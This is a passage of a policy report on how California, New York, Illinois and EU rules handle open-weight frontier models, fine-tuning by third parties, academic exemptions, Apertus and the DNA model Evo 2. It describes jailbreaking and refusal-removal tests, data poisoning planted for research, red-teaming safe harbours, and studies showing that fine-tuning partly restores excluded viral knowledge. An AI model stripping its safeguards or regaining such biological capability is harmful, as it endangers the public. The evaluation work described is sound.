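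The criticism of compute thresholds has held up better. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The paper proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, for example any company whose yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. This would cover a big company's smaller open releases, but not a start-up that fine-tunes one of them.

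### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but drops the $100 million condition, so it will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. Its stricter tier applies to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Two of the law's definitions affect open and modified models. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the law applies. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights.

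A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A smaller developer's report is brief and covers such things as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

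Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in it are legally binding. If a company promised to test every open-weight frontier model before release by maliciously fine-tuning it, it could be fined for skipping the test. But the law does not require that promise, so a company could comply by testing only the unmodified model and describing this accurately.

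SB 53 contains no general duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that fails its tests. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 allowed for a first harmful violation by the developer of the cheapest covered model. The penalty clause covers only large developers, though smaller frontier developers must also publish reports.

The incident rules fit closed models better than open ones. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If an open licence permits modification, an attacker's fine-tuning probably doesn't count as unauthorised. The developer would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk that its release materially contributed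 to, but only if a single incident caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Few open-weight models reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 4 both appear to fall well short. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a projection that around 30 models, open and closed, will exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

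### When a different company does the fine-tuning

SB 53 has no clause on fine-tuning by third parties, so whether they are covered depends on its definitions. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing to train it. If a start-up adds 10^21 FLOP to a published model that took 2 × 10^26, the result is still a frontier model, because the original run counts towards its total. But the start-up itself used only 10^21, so it is most likely not a frontier developer.

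The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it is hard to argue that the start-up "used" the original computing by building on it. That reading would require even a student who fine-tuned a frontier model over a weekend to produce a transparency report.

The original company doesn't have to report on the start-up's version either, because it didn't deploy that version. A substantially changed model can therefore need a new report if the original company made the change and published the weights, but not if the start-up produced and published identical weights.

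The gap can also leave large amounts of training uncovered. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds the same amount, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company used more than 10^26. On the more natural reading, the final model is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule would at least make the second company a provider.

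### New York and distilled models

New York's RAISE Act initially covered more models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers before signing the act, and she approved them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaces the original definitions with California's and has no clause on distillation, so a distilled model is now covered only if its training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The wording leaves unclear whether this total includes the compute used to generate the larger model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this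 among several open questions about synthetic data and compute thresholds.

Dropping the clause matters for open weights because distillation is one way open developers can catch up with closed models. But the clause would have been difficult to enforce. The dispute over whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from an Anthropic model shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell where a model's abilities came from.

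New York's law has the same gap for modified models as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning is not on that list, but the definition again depends on how much computing power a person has used.

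New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation.

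The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that a large developer in New York may argue that another person or company caused the alleged harm. A company that published its weights could blame whoever fine-tuned them. SB 1047 took nearly the opposite approach by voiding contracts that passed liability on. But the argument will seldom decide a case under RAISE, because most of the duties concern documents and reports, which a company can breach without hurting anyone.

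### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's thresholds "materially identical" to those of California and New York. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines a frontier developer in slightly different words, as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A lawyer could argue a little more easily from this wording that inherited computing counts, but nothing suggests legislators wanted to cover small modifiers.

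The main addition in Illinois's law is an independent audit, the part of SB 1047 that California did not revive. From January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years.

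The value of such an audit depends on what the company commits to in its framework. If the company commits to testing the model with refusals removed, the auditor can check whether it ran those tests. Otherwise, the company can pass without anyone having examined what a modified copy could do. The auditor has no reason to look at a start-up's version of the model.

### A start-up that publishes a fine-tuned model

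Suppose a company with billions in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs roughly $280 million at the chip price used above, and publishes the weights. A start-up fine-tunes the model to find flaws in computer networks. The fine-tuning takes 10^21 FLOP, costs less than $2,000 and, as a side effect, weakens the model's refusals. The start-up then publishes its version.

| Law | The company owes | The start-up owes |
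|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, if signed | Reasonable care, tests that consider later modifications, safeguards, yearly audits | Nothing |
| SB 53 | A framework, a report with risk assessments for its own release, incident reports within 15 days | Probably nothing |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Probably nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as in New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Probably nothing |

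None of these laws requires anyone to test the version that the start-up publishes. SB 1047 came closest, because it would have required the company to consider such changes before releasing the original. The three enacted laws leave that to the company's own framework. If someone later uses the altered model to attack a hospital, the start-up has no duty to report it, and the company must report it only if the incident is serious enough and counts as pertaining to its own model.

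The start-up may still have to describe its training data. According to the summary at the head of SB 53, an existing California law requires developers to document the training data of generative AI systems offered to Californians, including after a substantial modification. Ordinary tort law also applies, but neither requires the start-up to check whether its model has become dangerous.

If the start-up instead spent 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the fine-tuning, about $55 million, SB 1047 would have made it a developer with the full set of duties. It would probably still have no duties under the three state laws, because it would have used less than 10^26 FLOP itself. Above that amount, it would become a frontier developer. With revenue below $500 million, it would then have to provide the short transparency report and incident reports, but would not have to assess catastrophic risk.

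States could close part of this gap without regulating every modifier by requiring large developers that publish weights to test their models without safeguards and include the results in the reports they must already produce. New York may not need a new statute, since the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer, which includes input from the open-source community and is first due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, but it could propose wording for cases where two companies share a model's training.

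### Federal law

No federal statute appears to override the three state laws so far, and the voluntary federal review programme doesn't replace them. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting. When New York first enacted RAISE, Alston & Bird expected the Trump administration to challenge state AI laws within months.

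*The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), a federal bill whose text dates from July, uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the state laws. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would judge whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are adequate, not only whether the developer follows them. For published weights, judging adequacy is more useful than checking compliance, because an assessor could reject a framework that doesn't address what happens after somebody fine-tunes the model.

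## Apertus and the exemptions for academic research

Apertus is an unusually well-documented large general-purpose model built by universities. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it on 2 September 2025, a month after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. The team published the weights, the code, intermediate versions and the scripts for rebuilding the training data.

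### Between the two EU thresholds

The larger model has as many parameters and training tokens as the 70-billion-parameter example in the first section, so the standard formula again gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The team's estimate is slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 67 times the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and about two-thirds of the threshold for a systemic-risk model. The smaller version, at roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, is also above the general-purpose threshold.

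Apertus has an Apache 2.0 licence, so it should qualify for the open-source exemption. Even if the AI Act does apply, the universities don't have to run any safety tests. They only need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Later versions could change this. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 and called it an update, not an entirely new model. It can process images and audio, reasons better and is better at using software tools. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it builds on the first release and comes in the same two sizes. The Commission counts later training by the original provider towards a model's total, so the 70-billion-parameter version would reach the systemic-risk threshold after another

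(10^25 − 6.74 × 10^24) ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 7.8 trillion tokens

The universities did not state the training compute of version 1.5 in their announcement. They plan regular updates, which could together take the model past 10^25 FLOP even if no single update looked like a major new project. The model would then lose its open-source exemption, and the universities would have to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report incidents just as a large company would.

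### What the team documented and tested

Most of the team's compliance work concerned training data. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors not to take their content. In January 2025, the team checked these files for up to two million of the largest sites. It deleted the text of every site that had opted out of AI training, including text from before the opt-out. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and in nine languages it removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

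To stop the model from reproducing its training text, the team left about 2% of tokens out of the training objective, so that the model never learned a passage without gaps. The team tested this by adding thousands of passages from old books to the training data, some of them 128 times. The model generally recalled them no better than passages that were not in its training data. The exceptions were famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These also appear elsewhere on the web with slightly different formatting, so the gaps fell in different places.

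Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the smaller version of Apertus did worse at some tasks when they removed fine-tuning data whose licences were too restrictive. The average of the 13 scores they published fell from 46.6% to 43.5%. On a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 51% to 25% under strict marking but only from 54% to 39% under more lenient marking, so part of that loss probably came from how the model presented its answers. The team accepted the lower scores as necessary for responsible development.

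The safety tests were more modest. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the larger Apertus model gave harmful answers 31.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 12.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The team did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals. For the same reason, they jailbroke the model before testing it by hand on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

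The jailbroken model produced fragments of instructions that might impress a layperson, but the testers judged none more useful than what people can quickly find elsewhere. When the testers described procedures that experts know to be dangerous, the model did not identify their potential use in weapons. The team found nothing it thought warranted delaying the release.

This is a sensible test for a model of Apertus's ability, and better than testing only the refusals. But it is less demanding than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, because jailbreaking a model doesn't teach it anything. It also gives little assurance about later versions. The team filtered out toxic text, personal data and pages whose owners had opted out, but that is not the same as removing knowledge about weapons. If Apertus was harmless mainly because it was not very capable, a more capable version may be harmful.

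The Apertus technical report lists about a hundred contributors, including two advisers from the law firm Vischer. The main training run used about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $12 million at the $2 an hour used for earlier estimates. Few university groups could do the same without access to a national supercomputer.

### Where the research exclusions end

The EU AI Act excludes research in three places. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

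The exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) end when a developer places the model on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(6) can last longer, but only if research remains the model's sole purpose.

Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market, but only if the developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope*, a draft that the Commission's final guidelines have since replaced, quotes this condition from the Act's definition and lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. Neither the definition nor the example makes clear whether a university that gives a model away is engaged in a commercial activity.

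Suppose a university in the EU has trained a model like Apertus and is deciding what to do with it.

#### Internal study

If the university keeps the weights on its own machines and only studies the model, the Act's duties do not apply. But the European Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when its developer uses it internally in a way that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. A university that used its model to rank applicants, or to advise doctors in its teaching hospital, could therefore become a provider without publishing anything.

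#### Weights shared with named collaborators

If the university sends the weights to two other universities for a joint study, and nobody uses the model for anything else, the exclusions should still apply. This does not depend on the number of recipients, because the Act sets no minimum. The AI Office listed copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as a way of placing it on the market. A company that receives the weights to build a product looks much like such a customer, even if the university calls it a research partner.

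Limited sharing also depends on every recipient keeping the weights secure. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

#### Public release alongside a paper

A model that anyone can download is the hardest to keep within the research exclusions. A university may publish the weights only so that others can check its results, but it can't limit what people do with them. The case that Apertus's sole purpose is research is especially weak. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS's *Apertus* (2025) presents the model as a building block for chatbots, translation systems and educational tools. The Swiss canton of Ticino now uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and the news site Bajour uses it to prepare a daily newsletter.

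A university could strengthen its claim to the research exemption by allowing only research use in the licence. But a licence with that limit doesn't count as open-source under the Act. If the Commission rejected the research claim, the university would have to provide the full documentation for a general-purpose model, which it could have avoided by using a permissive licence. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, open release may therefore be legally safer than research-only release, although it gives the university less control over misuse.

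### Why universities ask for different treatment

Cost is the most obvious reason. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss, and a test on that scale would add substantially to the cost of a $12 million training run. A company can recover the money from customers, but a university would have to take it from other research.

Delay is also a problem for academics, whose grants and student contracts run for fixed periods. The Apertus team wrote that its tight schedule kept it from working out the best learning rate for the larger model, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. That is a short time in a project of several years, but it could make a small group miss a conference.

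Universities also do safety research that companies have little reason to do in public. For the memorisation experiment, the Apertus team had to control which text went into the training data and how often. They also planted a small amount of poisoned text so that researchers could study data poisoning in a model whose whole history is public. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on a company's finished model. Academics who study closed models also depend on access that the developer can restrict or end, which makes their work hard for others to repeat.

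These are good reasons to keep duties cheap and quick for universities, but not to exempt every university model, because the people who download a model get the same weights whoever trained it. A hospital or newsroom that builds on Apertus relies on the universities' tests just as it would on a company's. Hernández-Cano and colleagues advise against deploying the model without extensive adaptation and further testing. A blanket exemption would also give companies a reason to have a university partner train and release models that the companies would otherwise have to test.

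### Four ways to define an exemption

| Basis of the exemption | Effect on Apertus | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Exempt | Company-funded projects, spin-outs, very large academic models |
| Purpose | Exempt until release | Uses that the developer did not intend |
| Compute | Exempt from the EU's upper tier and from the US state laws | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Size or spending of the developer | Probably exempt | Free computing, small companies that take over a model |

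#### By institution

The final version of New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which universities in the state share computing. The university exemption is easy to apply to a university working alone.

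Few if any universities need the exemption yet, because New York's act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about 15 times the compute used to train Apertus. Alps, the supercomputer that trained Apertus, has 10,752 chips, and the team estimates it could repeat the training on 4,096 of them in about 90 days. At the same efficiency, reaching the New York threshold would occupy the whole machine for about 17 months, whereas 4,096 chips could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about four and a half months. If public supercomputers become much larger, the New York exemption will matter most for the academic models most likely to need testing.

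Joint projects are harder to classify. A company might supply the engineers and chips while a university supervises the work and publishes the paper. The AI Office suggested that the provider of a consortium's model would usually be the coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself, and that the Commission should decide case by case. If an exemption depended on the type of institution, this rule would encourage the partners to name the university as coordinator.

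Spin-outs raise a similar problem. Suppose a university trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and transfers it to a new company, which fine-tunes it and publishes the result. The university is exempt, and the company is probably not a frontier developer because it did not use that much compute itself. Before the final amendment, the National Law Review described the university exemption as conditional. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also made anyone who acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model responsible for it. Such a rule would cover the company only if the university kept no rights in the model. Universities often keep some, so the law should transfer the duties to whoever controls the next release.

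#### By purpose

An exemption based on purpose, like the EU's, treats a professor and a company scientist alike if they do the same work, and it protects early experiments without requiring anybody to measure compute. Its weakness is that a developer knows only its own purpose. EPFL's *Apertus* says the project "is not a conventional case of technology transfer from research to product", which may well be true of the university's intentions but is little guide to how strangers will use the weights. Such an exemption therefore works well for research inside the laboratory but poorly for a public release.

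#### By compute

A compute threshold exempts nearly all academic work but still covers a university with an exceptionally large public allocation of compute. It fails to cover small models trained on dangerous material, which are a particular concern in biology.

It is also harder to apply than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute from failed runs. The Apertus team tried a faster number format late in training, saw the model's errors rise sharply after about 300 billion tokens, and went back to an earlier version. On the larger model, 300 billion tokens take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. Counting this compute would not change Apertus's classification, but it could change that of a model just below 10^25 FLOP.

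#### By size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating organisations whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a threshold. They aim to cover the roughly five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on frontier models. The duties would apply to the whole organisation, including how it protects secret methods and guards against sabotage by employees. Almost all universities would fall below the threshold and so would not need a special exemption.

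Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose. Many research universities have revenue far above the $500 million a year that defines a large developer in California and New York, mostly from teaching, grants and hospitals. California's SB 53 has no exemption like New York's, so a private university that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP could fall into the stricter tier because of its tuition revenue.

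Even a spending test can miss a university that receives its computing free. Apertus's 6 million chip-hours might never appear in a university's accounts as spending on AI. A law could solve this by counting donated and publicly funded computing at its market price. The test would still miss a new spin-out that takes over a finished model, since the spin-out may have spent almost nothing by then.

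Rules that exempt universities may still affect them indirectly. One federal draft covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, but UIDP, an organisation for university–industry collaboration, expects it to affect universities through procurement and research agreements, because companies with legal duties may ask their academic partners for documents and tests.

None of these exemptions is enough on its own. An exemption based on purpose works best before a model is released. After release, an exemption based on both compute and spending is fairer than one for institutions, provided that another rule covers small models with specific dangerous abilities.

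### Alternatives to a legal duty

#### Conditions on public computing and grants

A university that needs 6 million chip-hours has to request them from a supercomputer's operator, which can set conditions before training begins. The operator could require a plan for testing the model with its refusals removed, and a second review before the team publishes the weights. It could also reserve part of the allocation for these checks.

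A basic test would need little computing compared with training Apertus. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the longest attacks took about 34 chip-hours on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The same attack on a model ten times as large would take roughly 350 chip-hours. One per cent of Apertus's training time, 60,000 chip-hours, would cover about 170 such attacks. Experts and suitable test questions would cost much more than the computing, and most universities would need help with both.

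*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (June 2026), combines rules for frontier AI with a national AI research resource. Congress could use such a bill to make testing a condition of access to large allocations of computing time. This would not affect projects that use a company's chips, and a funder's main sanction after a careless release is to refuse the next application. The conditions should apply only to large training runs, since a student who needs a few hundred chip-hours is unlikely to produce a dangerous general-purpose model.

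#### Ethics review

University ethics committees mostly protect the people who take part in a study. Training a model on public text may involve no participants, so the project can pass without anyone asking what the finished model could do. Stanford University has tried a broader approach called the Ethics and Society Review. Researchers applying for certain internal grants must describe the risks of their work to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel discusses the plan with them before Stanford releases the money.

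Such a review is useful early on, when a team can still change its training data or decide against publishing the weights. It can't replace testing, because neither the panel nor the researchers can know in advance what a general-purpose model will be able to do. Most ethics committees would also need outside experts to judge claims about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

#### Shared testing services

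A public testing service could give universities access to specialists they lack. Each university would submit its weights before release, and the service would remove each model's refusals, run the same tests on every model and report the results. One team could write the hazardous test questions and keep them secure, instead of every university writing its own. The results would also be easier to compare than those of tests that developers design and grade themselves.

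The service would need enough staff to avoid delaying releases. The US government's testing centre, with a budget of $10 million a year, could hardly test every academic model. It would help to let a university publish if the service had raised no concern within, say, 20 business days. A quick automatic test could clear most models, leaving experts to examine those close to a danger threshold.

#### Legal protection for outside evaluators

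Many academics test companies' models without building their own. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which safety tests may involve. Researchers who make such attempts risk losing their accounts or being sued.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two promises that companies could make to researchers who test their models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for this work, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company could not favour friendly researchers. Because an attacker could claim to be a researcher, the proposal depends on rules of conduct and some way of checking applicants.

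*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up paper by Longpre and colleagues, added proposals for standard flaw reports and a way to share them with every developer whose models might be affected, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others.

The EU's Code of Practice adopted part of this approach for systemic-risk models. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against the outside evaluators they admit for monitoring after release, as long as the evaluators keep to set limits. For tests before release, Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should have under the Code where appropriate, including enough computing power, documentation and any existing versions of the model with minimal guardrails. But the company largely chooses its evaluators, and the Code doesn't protect researchers the company turns down.

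Researchers need much less protection to study open-weight models, because no provider can close their account. They don't have to ask permission to alter Apertus or publish what they find, since its Apache licence allows both. Outsiders can repeat the universities' safety tests, try stronger attacks and examine the training data for the cause of a problem. Their findings can improve the next version, but if they discover a serious danger in the current one, other people will already have copies of the model.

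## Evo 2 and academic biological models below the compute thresholds

Evo 2 is an AI model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, built it with the chip company Nvidia and scientists from Stanford, UC Berkeley and other universities. They published the weights in February 2025. Like Apertus, it is open and largely academic, but it works only with genetic data, so laws written for general-purpose models hardly affect it.

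A genome language model learns much as a text model does, by predicting each letter from those before it. Its text is DNA, a long sequence made up of four chemical letters. The developers trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion of these letters from all domains of life and released versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters.

These predictions are useful because evolution tends to weed out harmful mutations. If the model gives a mutated gene a much lower probability than the normal one, the mutation may well cause damage. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes researchers using such scores to study Alzheimer's disease and the genetics of farm animals.

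Evo 2 can also generate new DNA. When it came out, Brian Hie, one of the project's leaders, thought its genomes probably wouldn't work in living cells yet, according to The Decoder's *Evo 2, an AI model that understands the language of life*. By the time Nature published the work about a year later, the team had used a fine-tuned version to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and stopped the target bacteria from growing. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The genome they designed has only 11 genes, so designing a larger organism would be much harder.

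### Why the current rules don't apply

The standard formula gives a rough figure for the training compute of the largest version:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is about 2% of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. These figures are only estimates because Evo 2 is built somewhat differently from a standard language model.

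Evo 2 exceeds the EU's indicative compute threshold for general-purpose models by a factor of 22. But that threshold is for models that produce text, speech, images or video, and a model that produces only DNA is probably too narrow to count as general-purpose. If so, the Commission can't designate it as a systemic-risk model, however capable a later version becomes. The first version of the US review programme excluded Evo 2 simply because its weights are public.

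The United States once had a reporting rule for such models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for AI models in general and 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their red-teaming. Evo 2's largest version would have been well above the biological threshold, although it is unclear whether a duty on "companies" would have covered a non-profit institute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before Evo 2 came out, and none of the US laws and programmes described so far has a similar threshold.

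The compute threshold is lower for biological models because a specialised model can be dangerous at a modest size. But the threshold does not depend on what is in the training data. If the Arc Institute had trained one version of Evo 2 with the genomes of dangerous human viruses and another without them, both would have used the same compute and had the same reporting duty.

### The viruses left out of the training data

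Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They kept bacteriophages, which don't infect human cells. This voluntary precaution is the genetic equivalent of filtering dangerous text out of a language model's training data.

According to the Arc Institute, leaving these viruses out of Evo 2's training data made the model worse at predicting the DNA of human viruses and the effects of mutations in them. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random".

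These checks are good evidence about the model as released, but not about copies that someone trains further on the viruses left out of its training data. People have downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone.

### Whether further training restores the missing ability

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested this with the 7-billion-parameter version. They compared the original model with one they had trained further on viruses that infect people. As a control, they trained a third version on bacteriophages to check whether training on any viruses would have the same effect. Two of the researchers had also worked on Evo 2, and its first author helped with the fine-tuning.

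They first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The other measure was whether a model could identify mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape the immune system. None of the versions had trained on that virus. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

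| Model | Median perplexity on 12 unseen human viruses | Score for immune escape |
|---|---|---|
| Original Evo 2 | 3.83 | About 0.5 |
| Trained further on bacteriophages | 3.73 | About 0.5 |
| Trained further on human viruses | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| A specialised tool for predicting immune escape | Not tested | 0.8 |

The further training restored only a little of the ability. A perplexity of 3.55 is still close to guessing, and the difference from the bacteriophage version was not statistically significant. The model did far better on the viruses it had been trained on, with a perplexity of 2.16, so most of what it learned did not carry over to others. The immune-escape result is more worrying because the model had learned something about a virus that was not in its training data, though it still performed much worse than the specialised tool.

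Black and colleagues may have underestimated the danger. To save computing power, they shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have weakened the model. They also tested only prediction, so their results don't show whether further training would help the model generate a working human virus. Immune escape is just one of the traits that could make a virus more dangerous. The researchers withheld some details of their methods and share their code only on request.

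Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also tested the 7-billion-parameter version and got mixed results. The model quickly recovered its ability to predict the DNA of viruses closely related to those in the further training, but little or none of it for more distant relatives. Its predictions of how mutations affect human viruses also improved, and their average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is still weak but much closer to the result of a model trained without any exclusions. Even before the further training, the model contained some of the relevant information.

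GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes from the two studies that leaving out data slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it. That seems right, and it means the safeguard depends on how hard the missing data is to obtain, which a model's developers don't control.

### How much risk such models add

Before a DNA sequence on a computer can infect anybody, someone has to turn it into physical DNA, assemble it correctly and test it under the right conditions. SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* notes that most people have neither the equipment nor the knowledge to do this.

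The bacteriophage experiment gives some idea of the difficulty, since 269 of the experts' 285 designs failed even though the virus was very small and harmless. Black's results also suggest that Evo 2 adds little risk in predicting immune escape, because a better tool already exists.

The best evidence on the other side concerns biological models combined with AI agents. Biological tools normally take expertise to use, and an agent could supply some of it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested agents based on seven leading language models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. The agents could also operate the two biological tools in the study, though most did so inconsistently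 and often mishandled data.

Closed models frequently refused the riskier tasks in that study, especially those involving viral proteins. These refusals protect the public only while would-be attackers depend on closed models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, warns that agents and biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. Testing Evo 2 by itself would miss these added risks. GovAI adds that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biological models, which would make technical skill less of an obstacle to that too.

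But producing a weapon takes much more than being able to run a tool. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* by Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, examined the tests that AI companies use and found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make bioweapons. This is largely because the tests provide so little information, and Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions. It suggests that studies of people doing physical laboratory work are probably needed to settle the question.

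Evo 2 itself probably adds very little for a novice today. A group with a laboratory and trained staff could get more from such a model and could tolerate many failed designs. Such groups are far fewer, but they are also the most able to retrain a model and obtain the missing data.

### How many biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, and most of those were leading general-purpose language models. Among the other models, mainly specialised biological ones, 1.4% had one.

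| Practice | Share of all models surveyed |
|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Test for a dangerous capability before release | 2.3% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| Published weights | 23% |
| Access only through an API | 3.8% |

The 1.4% comes to about 17 models. Roughly a third of those had dangerous sequences removed from their training data, as Evo 2 did, and only about one model used filters on requests or answers.

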